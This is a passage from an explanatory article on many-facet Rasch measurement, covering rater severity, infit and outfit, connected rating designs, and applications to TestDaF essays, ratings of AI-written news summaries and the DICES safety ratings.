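Researchers who study AI raters use the same equation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* replaces the report with a summary and the criteria with dimensions of summary quality. The meaning of "severe" depends on what a high score means. In *Rating the Raters*, a high score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

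### Estimating everything at once

Nobody can observe quality or severity directly. If a report gets low grades, it may be poor or its raters may be harsh, and the software has to separate the two.

The pass-or-fail case shows why this is possible. Suppose raters A and B judge the same reports on the same criterion. A report that both pass, or both fail, doesn't help us decide which rater is harsher, so we count only the reports on which they split. For a report of quality $\theta$, the model gives

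$$\frac{P(\text{A passes, B fails})}{P(\text{A fails, B passes})} = \frac{e^{\theta-\beta-\alpha_A}}{e^{\theta-\beta-\alpha_B}} = e^{\alpha_B-\alpha_A}.$$

The quality of the report cancels out, so we can compare two judges without knowing how good the reports are. If A passes 30 reports that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails, the ratio is 3, and we can estimate that B is about 1.1 logits more severe.

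Real data have many raters, several criteria and many missing grades. Winsteps, which distributes Linacre's program Facets, describes the data as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each grade. There are more equations than unknowns, and no set of values satisfies them all exactly. Facets searches for the *maximum likelihood* solution, the values that make the raters' grades most probable.

The program starts with a quick approximation and then, as a Winsteps tutorial explains, goes through the data many times. On each pass, it uses the current values to calculate expected grades. It raises a rater's severity if their actual grades add up to less than expected, and raises a report's quality if its grades add up to more than expected. Each change affects the others, so the program repeats the process until, according to Linacre's *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch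 Measurement (MFRM)*, the observed totals equal the expected totals. Missing grades cause no special difficulty because the program has no equation for a grade that nobody gave.

This method, *joint* maximum likelihood, estimates a separate quality for every report. It has no finite estimate for a report that gets the top grade from every judge, because a higher quality would always make those grades more probable. The software in *Rater Facets Models with Item/Rater Intercepts and Slopes* uses *marginal* maximum likelihood, which models the distribution of quality across all the reports.

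The scale also needs a zero point, because adding 5 to the quality of every report and the severity of every rater would leave all the differences, and so all the predicted grades, the same. Another Winsteps tutorial compares choosing a zero point to measuring mountains from sea level. The usual convention sets the average severity, the average difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to 0, and leaves the quality of the reports unconstrained.

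Severity is relative to the other raters in the analysis. If every overseer in an experiment accepts invented citations, their average severity is still 0. Only an outside standard, such as reports graded by experts, can show that the whole group is too lenient.

Few people find logits intuitive, so the software also converts its estimates back into grades. The *fair average* of a report is the grade to expect from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. In the four-grade example it is 2.98, whether a lenient or a severe rater graded the report. A rater's fair average is the grade to expect from that rater on a report of average quality.

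### Eighteen trained raters

Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute works through a complete analysis in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). In October 2001, 307 candidates each wrote an essay for TestDaF, an examination in German as a foreign language for people who want to study in Germany. The institute trained and monitored the 18 raters, who were specialists in German as a foreign language. Two raters graded each essay independently. One rater's only task was to regrade two essays from each of the other 17, which linked all the raters to one scale.

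Each rater gave an essay three grades, for overall impression, treatment of the task and language. The scale had four levels: below TDN 3 (counted as 2), TDN 3 (3), TDN 4 (4) and TDN 5 (5). The examiners averaged the six grades and rounded the result to get a candidate's final level.

In spite of the training, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40, a spread of 4.64 logits. The candidates' abilities had a spread of 14.93 logits, so the gap between the harshest and the most lenient rater was almost a third as wide as the gap between the best and the worst candidate. Six of the raters show the pattern:

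| Rater | Severity (logits) | Average grade given | Fair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.40 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 13 | 2.09 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| 14 | 1.83 | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| 10 | −1.02 | 3.48 | 3.94 |
| 03 | −2.01 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| 07 | −2.24 | 4.06 | 4.23 |

On essays of the same quality, Rater 16 would average 1.23 points lower than Rater 07, which is more than one level on a four-level scale. Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average grade, but Rater 14 had better essays to grade. Their fair averages are 0.79 points apart, a difference in strictness that a supervisor would miss by comparing only the average grades they gave.

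Some spread in the estimates would appear even if all the raters were equally severe, because each estimate has a margin of error. *Rater separation reliability* is the share of the variance in estimated severities that is not estimation error:

$$R = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{error variance}}{\text{observed variance}}.$$

Unlike most reliability coefficients, $R$ is undesirable when high, because a high value means that the raters reliably *differ* in severity. If all raters were interchangeable, it would be near 0. For the TestDaF raters it was .98. Eckes also reports a *separation ratio* $G$ of 6.42, which is the spread of the severities, corrected for error, divided by their typical standard error. The formula $(4G+1)/3$ converts $G$ into the number of levels of severity that the data can distinguish, which was 8.89 for these 18 trained raters.

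A high $R$ can also come from a large amount of data. If the raters' true severities have a standard deviation of only 0.2 logits and the typical standard error is also 0.2, $R$ is .50. With enough grades to reduce the error to 0.05, $R$ rises to .94, although the raters differ no more than before. The fair averages are therefore worth checking too, because they show whether the differences are large enough to change any grades.

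### Harsh raters who agree

Raters 13 and 16 graded the same 20 essays. They awarded the same level to 12 of them and never differed by more than one level, and their grades correlated at .84. By the usual standards they were one of the best pairs in the study. They were also the two most severe raters, and Eckes attributes their agreement to this shared severity.

Raters 13 and 03 graded 21 essays in common and gave the same level to only five. Rater 03 gave the other 16 a higher level than Rater 13 did, six of them by two levels. Their grades still correlated at .66, so they ranked the essays in a fairly similar order. Most of their disagreement came from a difference in severity of about 4 logits. A supervisor who kept only the pairs of raters who agreed would have kept the two harshest raters in the group.

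We cannot tell from the model which of these raters has the right standard. Eckes remarks that the most experienced rater may also be the most severe, because they notice small flaws that others overlook. In grading long AI-written reports, a rater who looks up every source may seem severe for the same reason. Correcting for severity would then raise grades that this rater had lowered for good reason.

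### What the correction changed

Candidate 111 was unlucky to be graded by Raters 13 and 16. Rater 13 gave 4, 4 and 4, and Rater 16 gave 5, 5 and 4. The average is 4.33, which rounds to TDN 4.

We can reproduce the correction from the published estimates. The candidate's ability was 5.38 logits and the thresholds were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70. For a criterion of average difficulty, the model predicts an average grade of 4.37 from Rater 13 (severity 2.09) and 4.29 from Rater 16 (severity 2.40). The mean of these is 4.33, which is what the candidate received. Setting the severity to 0 gives a fair average of 4.84, which rounds to TDN 5, the highest level.

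Candidate 059 was luckier and had two lenient raters. The candidate's average of 4.50 was enough for TDN 5, but the fair average was 4.12. Candidate 213 got 3, 3 and 3 from Rater 13, who was harsh, but 5, 5 and 4 from Rater 03, who was lenient. These differences cancelled out, so the average of 3.83 was close to the fair average of 3.88. With two harsh raters, this candidate could have been placed a level lower.

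Fair averages would have changed the level of 53 of the 307 candidates (17.3%), lowering 41 and raising 12. Yet the original and fair averages correlated at .96, which would normally be considered near-perfect agreement. Eckes describes the 53 cases as possible misclassifications that the analysis prevented. That description assumes that the average of these 18 raters is the right standard, and the study had no outside grades to test this.

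The fair average also doesn't reduce the ordinary uncertainty in each estimate. A candidate needs an ability of at least 3.76 logits for an expected grade that rounds to TDN 5. Candidate 111's estimate was two standard errors above that threshold, so the new level looks fairly safe. Candidate 091 also moved up from TDN 4 to TDN 5, but this candidate's estimate of 4.12, with a standard error of 0.83, was less than half a standard error above the threshold. Another six grades from equally severe raters could easily have put this candidate back at TDN 4. Even these standard errors may be too small, because the model treats several grades for one essay as independent evidence.

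### Infit and outfit

The model can correct for a rater's severity only if that severity is reasonably stable. Two statistics, *infit* and *outfit*, check this by comparing the rater's actual grades with those the model predicts.

For each grade $x$, the model supplies an expected grade $e$ and a variance $w$, which is large when several grades were plausible and small when one grade was nearly certain. The residual is $x - e$. For a rater who has given $N$ grades,

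$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(x-e)^2}{w}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-e)^2}{\sum w}.$$

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of 1. Outfit divides each squared residual by its own variance before averaging, so one very surprising grade can dominate it. Infit divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of their variances, which gives more weight to the grades that were hard to predict.

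In another invented example, a rater of average severity uses the same four-grade scale to judge reports on a criterion of difficulty 0. Reports A, B and C have quality 0, and report D has quality 4. The figures are rounded.

| Report | Grade | Expected grade | Variance | Squared residual | Squared residual / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| B | 3 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
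| C | 3 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| D | 3 | 3.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 6.83 |
| Sum | | | 1.58 | 1.52 | 8.37 |

Outfit is 8.37 / 4 = 2.09 and infit is 1.52 / 1.58 = 0.96. The rater graded the three ordinary reports normally but gave a 3 to report D, which nearly everyone would give a 4. High outfit with normal infit points to a few odd grades. Report D is worth rereading because the rater may have been careless or may have found a mistake that the others missed.

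High infit means a rater is generally erratic. Values well below 1 mean the grades are too predictable. Central tendency and halo can both cause this, and Eckes adds that two insecure raters may also cause it by consulting each other to be safe. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, warn that fit statistics also respond to random grading and to the distribution of the scores, so a low value alone doesn't identify the cause. Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting central tendency in particular.

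Linacre suggests an acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5, while others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. The TestDaF raters' values ran from 0.75 to 1.39, so the most erratic rater, Rater 15, falls within Linacre's range but outside the narrower one. The two harshest raters had unremarkable values of 0.93 and 0.82, which means they were consistently severe, and the model can correct for consistent severity. Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommended training raters to be consistent with themselves and accepting that some will stay harsher than others.

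### Should the data fit the model?

If a rater's infit is 1.8, we could conclude that something is wrong with the grades or that the model is too simple for this rater. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have argued for decades about which conclusion to draw.

David Andrich, who worked with Rasch in the 1970s, defends the model. Statisticians usually look for a model that accounts for the data, but Andrich (1998) writes in *Some Insights into Objective Measurement* that Rasch models are "justified as expressions of the requirements of measurements". The main requirement is *invariance*, which means that a comparison between two reports should not depend on which raters graded them, and a comparison between two raters should not depend on which reports they graded. Andrich (2002) argues in *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm* that the case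 for this requirement does not depend on whether the model accounts for any particular data set.

Andrich rejects the alternative of giving each rater a *discrimination*, a number that measures how strongly the rater's grades respond to quality. For a pass-or-fail grade on a criterion of difficulty 0, the log odds become $a_j(\theta_n - \alpha_j)$, where $a_j$ is the discrimination of rater $j$. Suppose two raters both have a severity of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5.

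| Quality of the report | Chance of a pass, discrimination 2 | Chance of a pass, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | .12 | .38 |
| +1 | .88 | .62 |

The first rater is harsher on weak reports and more generous to good ones, so which rater is more severe depends on the report. In the earlier calculation with raters A and B, quality cancelled out only because it counted equally for both. With unequal discriminations, quality remains in the ratio, and the estimated difference in severity would depend on the sample of reports.

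The British statistician Harvey Goldstein was one of the sharpest critics of the Rasch approach. *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, by Linacre and Fisher, quotes his objections and answers them. Goldstein complained that the approach comes close to blaming the data when the model doesn't fit, the reverse of normal statistical practice. He also saw no theoretical reason to want invariance. Linacre replies that without it, a claim such as "division is harder than addition" would always have to specify the ability level of the people it applies to. He concedes that other models may describe particular data sets better.

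Linacre also proposes a test that involves simulating answers under each kind of model, splitting the people into high and low scorers, and estimating the difficulty of the questions separately in each half. He says the two sets of estimates will agree only if the data came from a Rasch model or something close to it. But this shows only what happens when the data meet the requirement, not whether real raters meet it, and much of Goldstein's case depends on whether they do.

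Goldstein also points out that a test that mixes two different skills can still appear to fit a model with only one dimension. Linacre agrees, and recommends searching the residuals for patterns. If reports are graded on both accuracy and prose quality, and the two usually go together in the sample, the fit may look good even though $\theta$ is a blend of them. A well-written report full of errors would then be hard to spot from the estimates.

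In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno (2020) give each rater a separate discrimination parameter, which they call consistency, and separate thresholds. They asked 34 university students in Japan to write four essays each and grade one another's work. The students' estimated consistency ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so the many-facet Rasch model's assumption that all raters are equally consistent looks doubtful here.

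Uto and Ueno then checked whether different sets of grades led to similar estimates of a student's ability. They estimated the raters' characteristics from all the data, picked five or ten grades per student at random, and estimated each student's ability from only those grades. They did this 100 times and correlated the ability estimates. For a second comparison, they added ten raters who were told to grade badly in various ways, such as grading too strictly or using only certain grades.

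| Method | 5 grades | 10 grades | 5 grades, with the ten added raters | 10 grades, with the ten added raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .597 | .723 | .542 | .672 |
| Rasch model with thresholds for each rater | .617 | .764 | .569 | .705 |
| Uto and Ueno's full model | .651 | .774 | .608 | .752 |

The full model did best throughout, and its lead over the Rasch model was larger with the ten added raters. Separate discriminations without separate thresholds were not enough, since with five grades from the students alone, that version's correlation was only .604, lower than the Rasch model's. These correlations measure only how repeatable the estimates are.

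Three of the ten added raters were told to spend no more than 15 seconds on an essay. Their consistency was 1.16, 1.34 and 1.18, higher than that of most of the students who had graded without a time limit, although Uto and Ueno had expected them to be inconsistent. Someone who skims can apparently apply a superficial standard very consistently. High consistency is therefore poor evidence that a rater has read a long report with care.

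Extra parameters also need more data. In a simulation with 30 examinees, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.39 for consistency. With 100 examinees and five tasks, the error for consistency fell to 0.13. An experiment in which each overseer grades a dozen reports might give a rough estimate of severity, but is unlikely to give a useful estimate of consistency.

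*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) splits discrimination into one part for the question and another for the rater. The higher a rater's value, the more consistently that rater grades work of similar quality.

In practice, the two camps treat an erratic rater differently. For a Rasch analyst, the grades of a rater with an infit of 1.8 do not yet qualify as measurements. *Rating the Raters* treats poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the concept being measured. The analyst would look for the cause, and might rewrite an unclear criterion, retrain the rater or leave the grades out. A general model gives the same rater a low discrimination, which keeps the grades in but reduces their weight. If one rater has a discrimination of 2 and another 0.5, a one-point difference in the first rater's grade has four times as much influence on the estimated quality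 of the report. In a Rasch model, both would have the same influence.

Andrich, in *Controversy and the Rasch model* (2004), compares the model's defenders and critics to followers of rival scientific paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, both legitimate but incompatible. If he is right, neither evidence of better fit nor an appeal to invariance will persuade the other side. Someone with a set of graded reports may find it more useful to fit both kinds of model and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the reports that moved and the raters responsible deserve a closer look.

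Either approach can wrongly discount a rater who disagrees with the others for a good reason. Suppose nine raters admire a report and a tenth discovers that its key sources don't exist. If this happens often, the tenth rater's grades will fit the model badly. A Rasch analyst might drop those grades, and a general model would reduce their weight, because both approaches measure a rater's consistency against the pattern in everyone's grades.

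Raters can also disagree about what makes a piece of work good. *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments* (Wang and Engelhard, 2019) describes an American writing test in which seventh-grade students had to use evidence from source articles. Some raters marked essays down for using too little of the articles, others for borrowing too much. Two such raters could have the same average severity and still disagree about most of the essays, and estimates of their severity and discrimination would not show why. Wang and Engelhard use an *unfolding model*, in which each rater has an ideal point and gives lower grades to essays on either side of it.

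## How much overlap severity correction needs, and what it changed for AI-written summaries

The Rasch model could separate severity from quality in the German essays only because the raters graded some of the same essays. Suppose Rater 1 grades ten AI-written reports and gives them an average of 5, while Rater 2 grades ten others and gives them an average of 7. Rater 1 may be two points harsher, or may have graded reports that were two points worse. We can't tell which from the twenty grades alone.

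Suppose both raters also grade the same three additional reports. Rater 1 gives them 6, 5 and 7, and Rater 2 gives them 7, 6 and 8. Because the reports are the same, the one-point gap must come from the raters. Rater 1 seems to be about one point harsher, so the other point of the original gap would come from differences between the reports.

### Connected and disconnected designs

A *rating design* is a plan for who grades what. Four raters and five reports are enough to show three important cases. Each cell lists the raters who grade that report.

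| Report | Fully crossed | Sparse but connected | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Total grades | 20 | 8 | 10 |

In the fully crossed design, a harsh rater lowers every report's average. Denny (1990), in *A Comparison of Rater Calibration Methods*, therefore advises against adjusting scores when all raters have scored everything. In the sparse design, four reports have only one rater each, but all four raters scored report E, which connects them. A design is *connected* if a chain of shared reports links every rater to every other.

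The disconnected design has more grades than the sparse one, but they can't determine how severe Raters 3 and 4 are relative to the other raters. If we added one logit to their severity and one logit to the quality of reports C, D and E, the Rasch model would predict exactly the same grades. Eckes's Council of Europe chapter warns that comparing the severity of raters from different groups in such a design is misleading. A routine check of agreement between pairs of raters would not reveal the problem, because every report has two raters.

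The TestDaF panel came close to this. Without Rater 06, whose only job was to regrade two essays from each colleague, the other 17 raters would have formed three separate groups:

- 01 – 14 – 08 – 12 – 03 – 13 – 16
- 18 – 05 – 07 – 10 – 09 – 17 – 11, with 15 also linked to 07
- 02 – 04

Each dash stands for a pair of raters who graded between 19 and 28 of the same essays. Raters 15 and 07, for example, had 28 in common. Rater 16, the harshest, is in the first group, and Rater 07, the most lenient, is in the second. The pairs produced 614 readings of 307 essays, but Eckes could compare these two raters only because Rater 06 added 34 more readings.

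A large number of grades does not guarantee connection either. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors. The full data set was connected, and so was each set of three sittings the researchers tried, but the eighth and ninth sittings alone formed 19 unconnected groups.

Raters can also be connected without grading any of the same work. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes 32 people who each write three essays. Having all 12 judges read every essay would take 1,152 ratings. The minimal plan takes 96, because each essay has only one judge, and judges are linked by rating different essays by the same writer. Similarly, two raters of AI-written work could be linked by grading the same AI system's reports on different questions. However, this assumes that the system is equally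 good on both questions after adjusting for their difficulty. If it isn't, the analysis could mistake the difference for a difference in the raters' severity.

Random assignment can also substitute for shared reports. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* points out that if candidates are assigned to judges at random, we can treat the batches as equivalent and calculate severity from the judges' averages. This requires larger batches, because chance differences between them add to the error.

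### How many shared reports are enough?

A weak link can make the grades worse. In the earlier example with four reports and three raters, the variance was 0.67 for severity and 1.33 for the residual. The difference in severity between two such raters has a variance of 2 × 0.67, or about 1.33. If we estimate that difference from $m$ shared reports, both raters' residuals contribute to the error, so the error variance is 2 × 1.33 / $m$.

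| Shared reports | Error variance when comparing the two raters' grades | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

The table covers only the error from severity. With one shared report, the correction adds more error than it removes, and with two it makes no difference on average. Methods that pull uncertain estimates towards the average do less harm but also correct less. With random assignment and no shared reports, each rater would need about 32 reports to match the accuracy achieved with ten shared ones.

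The best way to spread the overlap depends on how many reports get a second reading. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compared several plans. When every piece of work had two raters, having each rater share many pieces with two colleagues worked slightly better than having them share one piece with each of many colleagues. When most pieces had only one rater, the best plan was for all raters to grade the same linking set, though the estimates were still less precise than when every piece had two raters.

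A linking set can be small. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had all the raters in a scoring session for an English speaking test grade six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. When she tried smaller sets, even one tape was enough to put all the raters on a single scale. High-scoring tapes gave the most stable links and low-scoring tapes the least stable. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) recommends a large set that covers the full range of scores. It also reports that two human raters per response connect the data better than one human and a scoring machine.

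In simulations by Wind and Jones (2018, *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*), a smaller linking set had little effect on estimates for the people being assessed but a larger effect on estimates of rater severity. A study of the raters themselves may therefore need more overlap than one meant only to correct grades.

A related problem arises when researchers want to compare this year's reports with last year's. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated two tests with different examinees but some raters and tasks in common. Linacre had suggested at least five shared raters and five shared tasks, without giving a basis for these numbers. Uto found that fewer were often enough:

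| Examinees and raters | Raters per piece of work | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | All 10 | About 4 |
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | 2 | About 6 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 4 | About 10 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 2 | About 12 |

If some of the shared raters and tasks had changed slightly between the tests, one or two more were needed. These are minimums, and Uto counts a link as good enough if the error is about as small as it would be for two tests that needed no linking. A link can meet this standard and still leave sparse grades imprecise. With 100 examinees, the typical error at that point was about 0.14 logits when every rater graded every piece, but about 0.30 when each piece had two raters.

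In real data, correcting for severity may improve scores very little. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, started with complete ratings of metaphors that 132 people had written. They deleted some ratings and checked how well the rest reproduced the corrected scores from the full data. When they deleted one of the three ratings for each metaphor, the correlation with those full-data scores was .93 for corrected scores and .90 for uncorrected scores. In a sparser version, all three raters graded 20 of the people and one rater graded each of the others, and the correlation was .74 with or without the correction. Much of the loss probably came from having one opinion instead of three, which no severity correction can repair. Primi and colleagues still conclude from their two studies together that the correction helps.

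### Lenient compared with whom?

Even in a well-connected design, severity is measured only relative to the panel, so leniency shared by all the overseers stays hidden. *Anchor reports*, which experts have also graded, can reveal it. If the experts give the anchor reports an average of 4 and the overseers give them an average of 6, the panel is two points too lenient by the experts' standard. An overseer who is half a point harsher than the panel is still a point and a half more lenient than the experts. In a Rasch analysis, the researcher can include the experts as additional raters, or fix the quality of the anchor reports at values estimated from the experts' grades and leave the overseers' severities unconstrained.

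For this purpose, the anchor set should include bad reports, even though Myford's low-scoring tapes made poor links. If overseers are lenient only towards fluent reports with false claims, a set of excellent reports will not reveal that leniency. More than one expert should grade each anchor, because one harsh expert would make the whole panel look lenient.

Raters may also treat anchors differently from their other work. Wind and Jones (2018), in *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks*, simulated raters who use a narrower part of the scale in live ratings than on anchors. This did not systematically reduce the precision of the estimates. That is reassuring about the links, but it doesn't establish that an overseer who is careful with anchors is equally careful with their other work.

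### Fifteen raters and nineteen sources of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested severity correction on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The data came from OpenAI's research on using people's comparisons of summaries to train models to write the kind people prefer. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. They rated coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality on scales from 1 to 7.

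Two or more raters graded 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was .50 for accuracy, .48 for coverage, .47 for overall quality and .31 for coherence. These values are low partly because the raters graded generously. Most gave a 7 very often, especially for accuracy and coherence, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all grades are the same. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same grade 68.5% of the time.

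T5, which was trained on human-written summaries of news articles, had the highest raw average of the language models. A smaller model with similar training came second, and a model trained from human feedback came third. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a many-facet Rasch model in which each rater had a severity and a separate set of thresholds. In the adjusted results, two models trained from human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that the raw averages had misrepresented the systems, because some had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

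### Does the new ranking hold up?

That explanation holds only if the harsh raters graded some systems more than others. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would then lower the scores of all 19, which would hardly change the order of the systems. Not every article can have had all 19 summaries graded, since 639 articles would then need at least 12,141 ratings, almost twice as many as there were. Some imbalance is likely, but it is unclear whether it was large enough to move two systems past T5.

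Severity also can't explain every change in the ranking. In the study's intermediate analysis, which left out rater effects, the human-feedback model had already moved from third place to second. Some of the movement must come from replacing raw averages with a Rasch-type scale.

The links between raters were weak too. Many summaries had only one rater, so their corrected quality depends entirely on the estimate of that rater's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system, which leaves an average of about 20 double-rated summaries per model. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links, so many pairs of raters probably shared one summary or none. The analysis could get other information about severity only by assuming that the raters' batches were equally good. The corrected average for each system is therefore much less certain than one would expect from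 6,312 ratings.

The separate models cause a more serious problem, because each has its own zero point. Suppose three raters with severities of 0, 0 and 3 logits grade system X, and only the first two grade system Y. Setting the average severity to zero lowers every severity in the model for X by 1, and so lowers the quality of every summary by X by 1 as well. Nothing changes for Y, so if the two systems are equally good, X now looks one logit worse. In the study, the raters differed in how many systems they graded, and their estimated severities varied from system to system. Uto notes that separately estimated results need linking unless the two groups of examinees, raters and tasks are alike. Without such a link, the new ranking is based on numbers from 19 scales that may not be comparable.

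Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the systems as an additional facet in one model, but could not estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one system, so we could add a logit to the system and subtract a logit from each of its summaries without changing any predicted grade. The claim's central comparison therefore came from separate analyses, and the gap between T5 and the two other models has no margin of error. One model for all the summaries, without a facet for systems, might work better. It would use all 371 double-rated summaries to estimate one severity per rater, and the researcher could then average the corrected quality of each system's summaries.

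Finally, a changed ranking is not evidence of a better one, because there is no true ranking to compare the old and new ones with. Denny had the same problem when he compared ten ways of treating scores from a school district's writing test, including leaving them uncorrected. The results differed substantially, but he could not say which method was best because nobody knew the true scores. In simulations, where he did know them, a version of the simplest correction worked well. This correction shifts each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average, and it depends on random assignment. Three more complicated methods generally did worse than no correction.

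The summary data allow a simpler check. Where one rater graded both the T5 summary and the human-feedback summary of the same article, we can subtract one grade from the other and average the differences. The rater's severity cancels out if it is constant, so this needs no Rasch model. If the human-feedback summaries also scored higher in this comparison, the new ranking would be much more convincing.

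The findings about individual raters are better supported than the ranking. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were severe for most systems. These patterns recurred in many separate analyses, so one weak link is unlikely to explain them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

### Ratings of unsafe conversations

A fully crossed design leaves little need to correct severity, but a Rasch analysis can still help explain why raters disagree. DICES is a public data set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into unsafe answers. In its smaller version, 123 people rated the safety of all 350 conversations. For *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations. The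 raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, such as whether the conversation contained misinformation or bias.

Agreement was poor by classical measures. Cronbach's alpha for the six questions was .65, a little below the usual minimum of .70. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement among all five raters, averaged .24 and ranged from .03 on policy guidelines to .62 on political affiliation. These figures do not distinguish raters who answer erratically from raters who apply different standards.

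The Rasch analysis suggested that the raters applied different standards. Severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, but each of the five raters was fairly consistent, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16. As with the ratings of hate speech, the most "severe" rater was the least inclined to call a conversation harmful. "Unsure" was never the most probable answer at any level of harm. The raters were in effect using a yes-or-no scale, and Niu and colleagues suggest either dropping the middle option or defining it better.

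Some of these findings did not require a Rasch model. All five raters judged the same 100 conversations, so their average scores would also have shown who was slow to report harm, and a count would have shown how rarely they chose "unsure". The model was useful mainly because it combined severity, consistency and use of the scale in one analysis.

The study's single scale of harm is also doubtful, since both the classical and the Rasch analyses suggested that the six questions measure several different things. A rater could be quick to see political bias but slow to see misinformation, and a single severity estimate wouldn't show the difference. The published article also still contains a passage about a nine-point scale that doesn't belong to these data, so its figures are worth checking before anyone reuses them.

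Niu and colleagues do not treat the differences in severity as errors to remove. DICES includes raters of different genders and ethnic backgrounds because it was designed to record different views of what is harmful. Correcting every score to the standard of an average rater would remove some of those differences.

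## Central tendency: judges who avoid the ends of the scale

The raters of unsafe conversations rarely chose "unsure", the middle of their three answers. Psychometricians call the overuse of end grades *extremity*, the opposite of central tendency. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rater with extremity might give mostly 1s and 10s. A rater who gives only 8s and 9s shows restriction of range, which is different from both extremity and central tendency.

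Checking raters for severity won't reveal these habits. Eckes and Jin estimated severity and centrality in two German writing assessments and found them only moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other.

### When bunched grades are accurate

Engelhard (1994), in *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition*, reported that when 15 raters graded 264 compositions, about 80% of the ratings fell in the two middle categories. This percentage is consistent with central tendency but can't establish it alone, because in the earlier four-grade Rasch example, an average rater with no such tendency gave one of the two middle grades 78% of the time to a report of quality 1.

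Grades may cluster in the middle because the work really is alike. If most of the reports are mediocre, an accurate rater will give mostly mediocre grades. The end grades may also be defined too strictly to use. If a 10 requires a report without a single flaw and a 1 requires a report with nothing relevant in it, even a rater willing to use the whole scale will stay between them. Linacre's guidelines for rating scales offer a rough check. Each category should have at least ten observations, and neighbouring thresholds should lie 1.4 to 5.0 logits apart. *Post hoc evaluation of analytic rating scales for improved functioning* applies these guidelines to nine-point scales for speaking ability.

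Crossed data, in which every judge grades the same reports, help separate these explanations, especially if the researcher adds a few reports known to be excellent or terrible.

| Pattern in the crossed data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One rater's grades bunch, while the others spread out and agree on the best and worst reports | Central tendency in that rater |
| Everyone's grades bunch on the ordinary reports but spread out on the added ones | The ordinary reports are alike |
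| Everyone's grades bunch on all the reports, including the added ones | Unusable end grades, or central tendency in the whole panel |

In the last case, it helps to compare how the raters use the scale on different criteria. If the same raters use the whole scale for clarity but never for accuracy, the wording of the accuracy grades is the first thing to check. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* formalizes this comparison by giving each rater and each criterion a separate set of step difficulties.

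Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that the many 7s in their ratings of summaries might reflect good summaries or raters who could not tell the levels apart. Without crossed data, it may not be possible to tell which.

### The overseer who always says 4

Suppose experts grade five reports 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. Overseer A gives every report a 4. Overseer B reads carefully but grades one point harsher than the experts, giving 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5.

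| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the experts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average difference from the experts | 0 | −1 |
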